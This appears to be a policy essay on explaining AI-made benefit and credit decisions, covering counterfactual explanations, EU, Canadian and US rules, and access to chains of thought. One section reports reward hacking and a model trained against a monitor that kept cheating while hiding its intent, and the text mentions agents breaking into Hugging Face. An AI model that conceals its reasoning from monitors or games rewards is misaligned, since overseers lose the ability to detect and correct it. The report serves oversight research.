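A task that requires written reasoning from today's models may not require it from next year's. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI tested how well models solve maths problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested managed problems of about six minutes at most. A lot of routine casework takes an official less than 40 minutes, though maths problems and benefits claims aren't directly comparable.

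OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable, though it calls its measures imperfect. AISI's researchers reached a similar view from testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

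If a model no longer needs to write in order to decide, an agency has less reason to assume that the saved text shows how the model decided. However, a model that is harder to monitor is not necessarily less faithful.

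## Who should be able to see the reasoning?

A saved chain of thought does not help a claimant whose payment was stopped if only the agency can read it, and it may not help her much if the agency sends her all of it. At least four audiences have a reason to see some information about the stopped payment.

| Audience | What it needs | Useful form | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claimant | The fact that decided the case, and how to correct it | A short letter and someone to talk to | Send evidence or appeal |
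| The court | The original reasons and the evidence for them | The whole file, under seal if necessary | Cancel the decision or order more disclosure |
| The auditor or regulator | Logs and error rates for many claims | Direct access to the data and the system | Find patterns and press for changes |
| The public | The rules the agent applies and how often it is wrong | Published policies and totals, without personal data | Campaign, vote or investigate |

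### The claimant: one fact and a way to correct it

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the result to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The claimant might receive this one:

> We would have kept paying you if you had shown us that the $900 your sister sent in March was a loan.

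The sentence reveals almost nothing about the model. If she understands it, and not every reader will, she knows what to dispute and what evidence to look for.

Software can find counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the result they wanted. In the version that Wachter and colleagues describe, it looks for an altered file, x′, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

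> λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second is large when the altered file differs a lot from the real one. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The smallest change that would have reversed the decision is not always the most useful one to report. Suppose the income limit is $1,000 and the agent counted $1,040, including the sister's $900. The software might produce "We would have kept paying you if your income had been $40 lower." This is true, but it could lead the claimant to work fewer hours when she should be disputing the $900. An agency could also choose whichever true sentence is hardest to challenge. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several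 counterfactuals, which would make this kind of selection harder.

The agency can test a counterfactual before sending it. In the invented audit of this claim, a signed loan agreement made almost no difference, so the sentence about the loan would have been false, and finding the agreement would probably not have helped the claimant. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, objects that the usual methods of explaining complex models only approximate how they work, so people can't rely on them to challenge unfair decisions. A tested counterfactual partly avoids this problem because it is a prediction about what the system would do with a different file, not a description of the computation inside.

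### A phone contract for €10 a month

EU law comes close to requiring explanations of this kind, even from private companies. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her credit standing insufficient. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good.

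An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving CK "meaningful information about the logic involved" or properly explaining why it couldn't. The City of Vienna then had to enforce that ruling (described in the law firm Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*), but nobody was sure what the company had to hand over. A Vienna court put the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

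The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason, so forty pages of chain of thought would probably not be enough either.

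This test does not depend on the amount of money involved. The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but once it applies, a customer refused a €10-a-month contract is entitled to an explanation she can use. She may have to wait years for it. In CK's case, the Vienna court sent its questions in February 2022 and got its answer three years later. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to explanation.

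### The court: the whole file, including the secrets

A judge reviewing the stopped payment needs more than the letter. Caputo proposes that the official record of a decision made with AI should include a "Model and System Dossier", which documents the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The judge could then check whether the agency had tested the version that stopped the payment.

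But the company that built the model may say that some of this is a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet made that argument against CK, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling 'procedures'* (Newman, 2025) reports that EU judges had never had to resolve such a conflict between data access and secrecy before. The Court of Justice held that a company must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that a country may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at risk. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* (datenschutz-notizen) explains that the ruling affects section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act.

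American courts often use protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts examine confidential material but forbid them to reveal it or use it for anything else. In a federal gun case in New York in 2016, a judge ordered the city's crime laboratory to give the defence the source code of its DNA-matching software. A defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice. The laboratory defended the software. The protective order kept Adams from discussing the code publicly until 2017, when the judge lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

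For someone contesting a decision, a protective order has a big advantage over the European procedure, because a regulator or judge who looks at the secret material alone may miss a mistake that an expert hired to find mistakes would catch. But the claimant first has to file a lawsuit and hire an expert, who could easily cost more than several months of her benefits. Other people harmed by the same fault may also not hear about it.

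### Why AI companies show a summary

The agency may not have the full chain of thought to share. Developers who use Anthropic's Claude models through its programming interface never receive the raw text, according to Anthropic's documentation. They get a summary, and on many models the default setting leaves out even that. According to Anthropic's support pages, the reasoning itself arrives in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with their next message so that the model keeps its context.

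OpenAI doesn't show developers its models' raw reasoning either, but it offers summaries. Vercel, whose service connects developers to many companies' models, has a guide to requesting these summaries that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example. Google introduced summaries of its Gemini models' thoughts in 2025. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can save everything the model writes, including its reasoning, which could be a good reason to choose one.

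Otherwise, the agency's contemporaneous record may contain only a summary by another model. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that a different model wrote the summary, and told customers who needed the full text to contact the sales team. Such a summary is written afterwards by a model that did not make the decision. If the original chain of thought mentioned the old fraud allegation once in 3,000 words, the summary might leave it out. An agency that expects to defend its decisions in court should settle access to the full text before signing the contract.

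Companies have several reasons for holding back the reasoning text. Competitors could train their own models on it. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to be able to monitor the chain of thought. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, says that summaries of the reasoning are meant to prevent misuse.

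### How an audience can change the text

The monitoring argument is the most interesting of these because it applies even to a company with no competitors. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without rewarding or penalising the text before them. Training then puts little pressure on a model to keep a bad plan out of its chain of thought, and models that cheat often write that they are going to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives "Let's hack" as an example.

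If the company rewards text that looks acceptable, the model can earn the reward by behaving better or by leaving out the incriminating sentence. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

Showing the text to customers could push companies towards this kind of training, because they have a strong incentive to get rid of offensive or legally awkward lines that customers can read. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its chain of thought, their reactions to it may indirectly influence later training. Chief Justice Gibbs's worry in *Osmond* about officials' candour applies to models too.

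The argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* supports showing the raw chain of thought to monitors before customers, though the paper makes no recommendation for or against showing it to users. The argument is also a better reason to give users summaries than trade secrecy is, because a company can train a separate summariser to be polite without changing the chain of thought that the monitors read. Disclosure in lawsuits would bring back some of the pressure to change the chain of thought itself, since a company might train its model to avoid whatever sentence embarrassed an agency in court.

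Training can also make chains of thought more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that did this, even in models whose monitorability had already declined, and links the gains to greater faithfulness. Researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. If they survive, the case for keeping the reasoning from customers will be weaker, because a company could reward informative reasoning directly and check whether it stays informative once customers can read it.

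### The auditor: many cases and a look inside

An auditor needs the agent's logs and the results for many claims, because these can reveal a pattern of mistakes that a court hearing one case might never discover. Suppose an auditor rechecks 500 stopped payments and finds 30 mistakes, an error rate of 6%. Sixty of the claims involved money from relatives, and 18 of the mistakes are among them. The error rate is 30% for those claims and under 3% for the rest.

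The agency's auditor can rerun claims, but can't see how the AI company trained the model or what its internal tests found. In 2026, two of the largest AI companies began to let outside evaluators examine this kind of information. These evaluators study severe risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, not benefits claims, but their agreements are the most detailed recent attempt to give experts material that a company won't publish.

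Anthropic announced in October that it was giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. The company compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

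METR published two reports on 5 November that show how this works in practice. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree publicly with Anthropic on an important point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

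OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks sounds a lot like contract work. The other two have published their terms:

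- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo explains that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
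- Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to raw chains of thought and to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects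 to deepen the arrangements.

These restrictions matter because internal messages can show that an explanation is false, as they did in the census case. An assessor who sees a model's raw chain of thought but not the staff's discussions may learn a lot about the model but much less about why the company decided to use it.

### The public: must everyone else trust the insiders?

If only experts see the full reasoning, the people affected have to trust those experts. The claimant didn't choose the auditor and can't read the file that the auditor found reassuring. The companies also have a good deal of influence over their evaluators. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. An evaluator who is critical could reasonably worry about not being invited back.

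Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, makes this objection from the evaluators' side in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that readers can form their own views. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publication would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time make full disclosure impossible. METR's report on the attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

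METR's report on Anthropic's research falls well short of this standard because outsiders can read its conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it. METR has the right to describe what is missing, which helps readers decide how much weight to give the conclusion but doesn't let them check it.

A benefits agency has fewer trade secrets to protect than an AI company, but its files contain private records such as bank statements. It could publish the rules its agent applies, such as when money from a relative counts as wages, along with error rates and the number of successful appeals. It could also publish the agent's results on a few hundred invented claims, so that anyone could look for bad decisions without seeing real people's data. Keeping some details secret would still be sensible, because if the agency announced that its agent ignores deposits under $200, dishonest claimants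 would split their wages into smaller deposits.

Publication alone doesn't make a decision understandable. Caputo gives the example of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Revising that one number took three years and 700,000 public comments, and the agency's explanation ran to 200 pages, although the law requires a concise statement. Anyone could read the explanation, but few people outside the dispute are likely to have done so. The public often depends on journalists, charities and researchers who have the time to read such disclosures.

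### A wider audience or a better-equipped one?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways in which monitoring a chain of thought can fail. The text may leave out relevant information, it may be unintelligible, or the monitor may understand it and still draw the wrong conclusion. Expertise helps with the second and third problems but not the first, because readers can't find a factor in the text if the model never wrote it down. Someone who can run the system again with a different file might detect its influence.

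That is a strong argument for equipping a few people better when a mistake would be very serious. Apollo Research makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In the attack that METR investigated, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, so evaluators need access while the company is still building the model. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

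Whether high stakes call for a wider audience depends on why they are high. When an agency refers one claimant for prosecution, the harm to her is severe, but publishing her file would add to it. She needs a lawyer and an expert who can examine the raw chain of thought under a protective order and rerun the model on her claim without the old fraud allegation. When an agency starts counting gifts from relatives as income for 40,000 people, each may lose only $10 a month, but the change is a policy, and the public should be able to see it and object. A decision to use a model that might cause a catastrophe puts nearly everyone at risk, so experts need to see the evidence that is too dangerous to publish, and everyone else needs to see as much of the rest as possible.

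## Which rules already tie AI transparency to the stakes?

Canada's federal government sorts its automated systems into four levels of impact and imposes stricter duties at higher levels. The European Union and the United States mostly set a single threshold, and only decisions above it carry a right to an explanation or a set of safeguards.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and binds about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only give an officer a score or a summary, and some rule-based software as well as AI. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well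 as collecting tax, is exempt because of its own statute.

The idea of tying transparency to the stakes comes from administrative law. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, how much procedural fairness officials owe depends on the decision's importance and its effect on people's rights. The Supreme Court of Canada held something similar in *Baker*.

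Before a system goes live, the department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a score. In the May 2026 version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points and 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77. The calculation is simple:

> Score = risk points ÷ 169

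A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points first deducts 15% from its risk points. The score then determines the level.

| Level | Score | Effects that decisions at this level often have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

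Reversibility and duration count toward the score for the impact section, which has 20 questions worth up to 52 points. They can't settle the level alone, because the level depends on the total score, not on the descriptions in the table. The data section, which covers matters such as the use of personal information, is worth up to 55 points. A system with full points for impact and type of decision but none elsewhere would score 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score like that, but even a system that causes irreversible harm needs points from other sections to reach Level IV.

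A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. So a department that never found out whether a wrong decision can be undone may get a lower risk score than one that knows it can't.

### Two of the agent's actions

If the benefits agent worked for a Canadian federal department, its reminders would probably not be assigned a level. Under the guide, clerical tasks and emails triggered by defined keywords fall outside the directive, and a routine reminder is similar. A wrong deadline sent to 40,000 people might do serious harm, but the department would have had no reason to score the system that sent it.

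Stopping a payment is an administrative decision, so the directive would apply. Suppose the department's questionnaire answers give the system 96 risk points, or 57%. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also gets 62 mitigation points, for measures such as audit trails and consultations, it deducts 15% of the risk score. The resulting 48% puts the system at Level II, where the agent may stop payments without a human decision. These scores are invented, but any system with between 51% and about 58% before the deduction would also drop to Level II.

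This has some logic because good safeguards make errors less likely, but a claimant who wrongly loses $1,200 a month loses the same amount at either level.

The questionnaire also scores a system as a whole rather than each of its functions. If the department assessed the whole agent, a request for a payslip would come under the same rules as a stopped payment. If it assessed each function separately, it would have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

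### Does the explanation get deeper?

The explanation requirements have only ever had two tiers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) required departments with Level I systems to explain common results, and a page of frequently asked questions was enough. At Levels II to IV, it required a meaningful explanation with any decision that denied a benefit or service or involved regulatory action.

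Later versions kept these two steps but said more about what each requires. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the directive's fourth review, gives the fullest account. At Level I, the department publishes a general plain-language explanation of how the system works, including its role, the data it uses, the criteria it applies and the results of any audits. At the higher levels, a person who is refused something must also get an individual explanation of the reason for the decision, the principal factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output.

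The draft would vary other duties more than the explanation:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, after a refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Outside review | None | At least one kind of expert | At least one kind of expert | At least two kinds of expert |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
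| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), an overview of the draft, labels the individual explanation "Level 3, 4", but the 2021 and 2023 versions of the directive start it at Level II.

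So explanations get deeper at only one step, near the bottom of the scale, where the requirement changes from a web page to a letter that must address one person's case. A person harmed by a Level IV system is owed no fuller explanation than a person harmed by a Level II system. At higher levels, there is more checking and a more senior official takes responsibility.

Courts may require more detailed explanations than the directive does. The directive's explanations are in addition to any other legal requirement, so *Vavilov* would still require an official who stops somebody's only income to give reasons that reflect the stakes.

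None of these versions requires anyone to test whether the principal factors in a letter are the ones that produced the result. The draft suggests describing the decision tree, or the scores or weights of certain factors. This works for a system that adds up points, but the benefits agent's language model has no short list of weights to copy into a letter. Its letter would depend on a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation, and either could leave out the old fraud allegation.

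### What has changed since 2019

The directive first covered only services to people outside government. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the 2023 amendments extended it to internal services, which brought in decisions about federal employees. The amendments also required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launching a system.

The 2024 draft would require, at every level, a notice that a system is involved, while earlier versions required none at Level I. It also dropped the duty to release the government's own source code, because no other government code has to be released. Since late 2024, the questionnaire has grown from 51 to 65 risk questions and from 34 to 41 mitigation questions. The added questions may make the level more accurate, but they don't change the letter a claimant receives.

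### Has Canada followed its own rule?

Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that departments had published only five assessments since the directive took effect. They worked on data and AI policy at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees compliance, and they offered some innocent explanations: the directive applied only to systems developed or bought since April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about the directive. But they also reported that the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the directive, and that the directive did not define a "meaningful explanation".

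The number had risen to 22 by August 2024 (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The government's first public AI register, released in November 2025, gives some idea of how many systems could be involved. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 39% of the systems were already in production.

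Dividing 22 by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the counts are more than a year apart and the register includes many tools, such as chatbots that help staff search documents, that may make no decisions about anyone. Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal, but an internal tool could still fall under the directive if it ranks claims or recommends refusals. One entry describes a system that identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing.

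The register's entries usually describe the technology and the hoped-for efficiency in more detail than the staff's role in decisions. Many don't mention errors or limits. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". That is a fair criticism of the entries, but they did not study how staff use the systems.

Vague standards may explain part of the problem. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). The 2024 draft proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply (*SCITUS*, 2026), so the effect of the latest changes is still hard to judge.

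### Europe's lines

The GDPR has a single threshold. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that provision in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

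Only the second condition concerns the stakes. If a caseworker makes a real decision to stop the claimant's $1,200, with the agent's recommendation as one consideration among several, neither Article 22 nor the extra information in Article 15 applies, however much the claimant loses. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) uses migration and asylum systems to argue that the legal definitions don't capture the many ways software assists officials without replacing them. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when a caseworker signs whatever the agent recommends.

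The EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with AI. It sorts AI uses into several tiers, from banned uses to those with almost no duties, but its right to an explanation applies only to certain high-risk uses. These include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and assessing creditworthiness, which the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover in separate sections. Using AI to stop a benefit payment would therefore be high-risk, but using it only to send reminders probably wouldn't be.

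Article 13 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask that organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers human decisions based on the system's output, so the claimant could use Article 86 when her caseworker's involvement had ruled out Article 22. The required depth of explanation is the same whether she loses all her income or a smaller but still significant part of it.

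Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement also applies to Article 13.

The start date for Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amendment, proposed delaying three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. It did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a later chapter on enforcement. On that wording, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An agency could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a claimant may be unable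 to use the right before then.

### America's "high-impact" category

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets a single threshold for federal agencies. A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies put 445 of their reported uses, about one in eight, in this category. They apply the definition themselves, so the share depends on their judgement as well as the stakes.

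An agency must test a high-impact use of AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, people must be able to get a human review and appeal. The memorandum has no general requirement to explain each decision to the person affected, so a claimant whose payment has stopped would have to find a right to reasons elsewhere. The memorandum also has a competing aim. Caputo notes that it directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI".

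### Refused a loan? The lender must say why

American credit law is older than any of these rules and, on one point, stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule applies to both a $300 store card and a $300,000 mortgage, whether the decision is human or automated.

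The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons for refusing credit, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. A lender that scores applicants may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. Lenders therefore have a legal duty to give reasons that are faithful to the decision, though they have some choice in how they pick those reasons.

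Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 20 for existing debts. Applicants who narrowly passed averaged 25 and 32, so employment is the larger shortfall, at 15 points against 12. All applicants averaged 28 and 50, which makes debt the larger shortfall, at 30 points against 18. The commentary accepts both methods, so a lender could truthfully list either factor first. Depending on which comes first, the applicant might wait a year in the same job or pay off a card.

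These comparisons are possible because a traditional scorecard adds up points, so each factor contributes a definite amount. A lender using a complex model must still give the actual reasons, but this is harder because the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, and different methods of estimating can produce different reasons.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What counts as high stakes | What the institution must disclose | To whom | Must anyone test that the explanation is faithful? |
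| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | A score above 25%, for an individual explanation | The reason, the main factors and how officers used the output | The person refused, with a general explanation for the public | No, though outside experts review the system |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects from a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person affected, on request | No, but a regulator or court can examine a dispute |
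| AI Act, Article 13 | A use or product that the Act classifies as high-risk | Instructions, including accuracy and limits | The organisation using the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A listed high-risk use with significant effects on the person | The AI's role and the decision's main elements | The person affected, on request | No |
| M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Mainly an entry in a public inventory | The public | No, though the agency must test performance |
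| US credit law | No minimum; any refusal counts | The specific principal reasons | The applicant | No, but the reasons must be the actual ones |

Only Canada measures the stakes by degree. The AI Act relies largely on a list of uses, which is easier to apply but treats every listed use alike. The rule with the strictest wording about giving true reasons doesn't take the stakes into account.

### A ladder or a single line?

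The best argument for a ladder of duties is cost. Outside experts and cabinet approval may be worth paying for when a system could end thousands of people's income, but they would be wasteful for one that sorts applications for fishing licences. If a law sets only one threshold, its duties have to be affordable for every system above it, so they may be too weak for the most serious cases. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends matching human oversight to risk for similar reasons, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements for high risks and lighter ones for low risks.

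Increasing duties in small steps can also reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold, because there is less to gain from avoiding each step. Under the GDPR, an organisation can escape the duties attached to automated decisions by involving a human enough that the decisions no longer count as solely automated. Not all of Canada's steps are small, though. Dropping from Level III to Level II removes the requirement for a human decision-maker, and departments calculate their own scores.

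The strongest argument for a single threshold is that claimants can use it more easily. Someone refused a loan can ask for the reasons knowing only that she was refused. Under a tiered system, she would first have to find out how the department answered 65 questions, and would struggle to dispute the answers. Courts can also clarify one phrase, such as "similarly significant", over many cases, whereas a department can revise a questionnaire every year or two. If software makes individual letters cheap, withholding them from people with less at stake saves very little.

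These arguments apply best to different duties. A single threshold suits the explanation letter, which is cheap to send and which the claimant has to know she can demand. Testing and outside review are expensive and she never sees them, so they suit requirements that rise in steps with the stakes. Canada's directive already comes close to this division, with one main step for explanations and several for the other duties. It could add a test of whether the explanations reflect how the system decided without a new structure. The experts who review a Level IV system could rerun a sample of its decisions without the factors named in the letters and publish how often the result changed.

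## How should the stakes of an AI system's actions be judged?

Before a rule can demand more from high-stakes systems, someone has to identify them, usually before they have acted. Canada uses a questionnaire that produces a score, and the EU's AI Act relies on a list of uses, but neither settles what to measure. A benefits agency could get very different answers depending on whether it assessed one letter, one claimant's whole case, or everything its AI agent does in a year.

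### Many small decisions

Suppose software at one agency makes 400,000 decisions a year worth $40 each, and software at another makes a single decision worth $50,000. Each decision has a 3% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the harm, as in the cost-benefit reading of *Mathews*.

| Decisions | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
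| 400,000 | 3% | $40 | $480,000 |
| 1 | 3% | $50,000 | $1,500 |

The small decisions cause 320 times as much loss in total, but a rule applied to each decision separately would set stricter requirements for the system that makes the large one.

The large decision still matters, because someone who wrongly loses $50,000 may lose their home. Most of the 12,000 people who lose $40 will cope, though for some of them it is a week's food. The size of a person's loss is a good guide to what the agency owes them, such as a hearing or a careful letter, but the total loss is a better guide to how thoroughly the system should be checked.

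Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, uses an Australian case to argue against sorting welfare systems into risk tiers at all. The country's benefits agency misapplied the law on dividing a person's earnings between two payment fortnights. Each mistake was small, but they built up over long periods and produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. A tiered scheme might have classed each calculation as low risk. This is a good objection to rating calculations one by one, but a weaker objection to tiers themselves, because rating the calculations together would have put the system in a high tier.

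### When every case contains the same mistake

A 3% error rate can describe two different systems. In one, the errors are independent, like typos. About 12,000 of the 400,000 decisions will be wrong, and the number will almost always be between 11,700 and 12,300. In the other, the software applies one rule to everybody, and there is a 3% chance that the rule is wrong. The agency will probably make no mistakes, but if the rule is wrong, all 400,000 decisions will be wrong and people will lose $16 million. The expected loss is $480,000 in both cases.

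The second system is more dangerous. If the rule is wrong, everyone it harms needs help at once, and helplines and tribunals can't cope. The error is also harder to notice because all the cases are wrong in the same way, so comparing them reveals nothing odd. The advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can stop it once someone has found it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how long that can take. It used simple arithmetic, not a language model. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency.

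A hypothetical worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the A$16,900 over 26 fortnights, so the worker appears to have hidden A$650 in every fortnight on benefits. The same thing could happen to anyone with uneven income, and the court said it should have been obvious that many people on benefits had uneven income.

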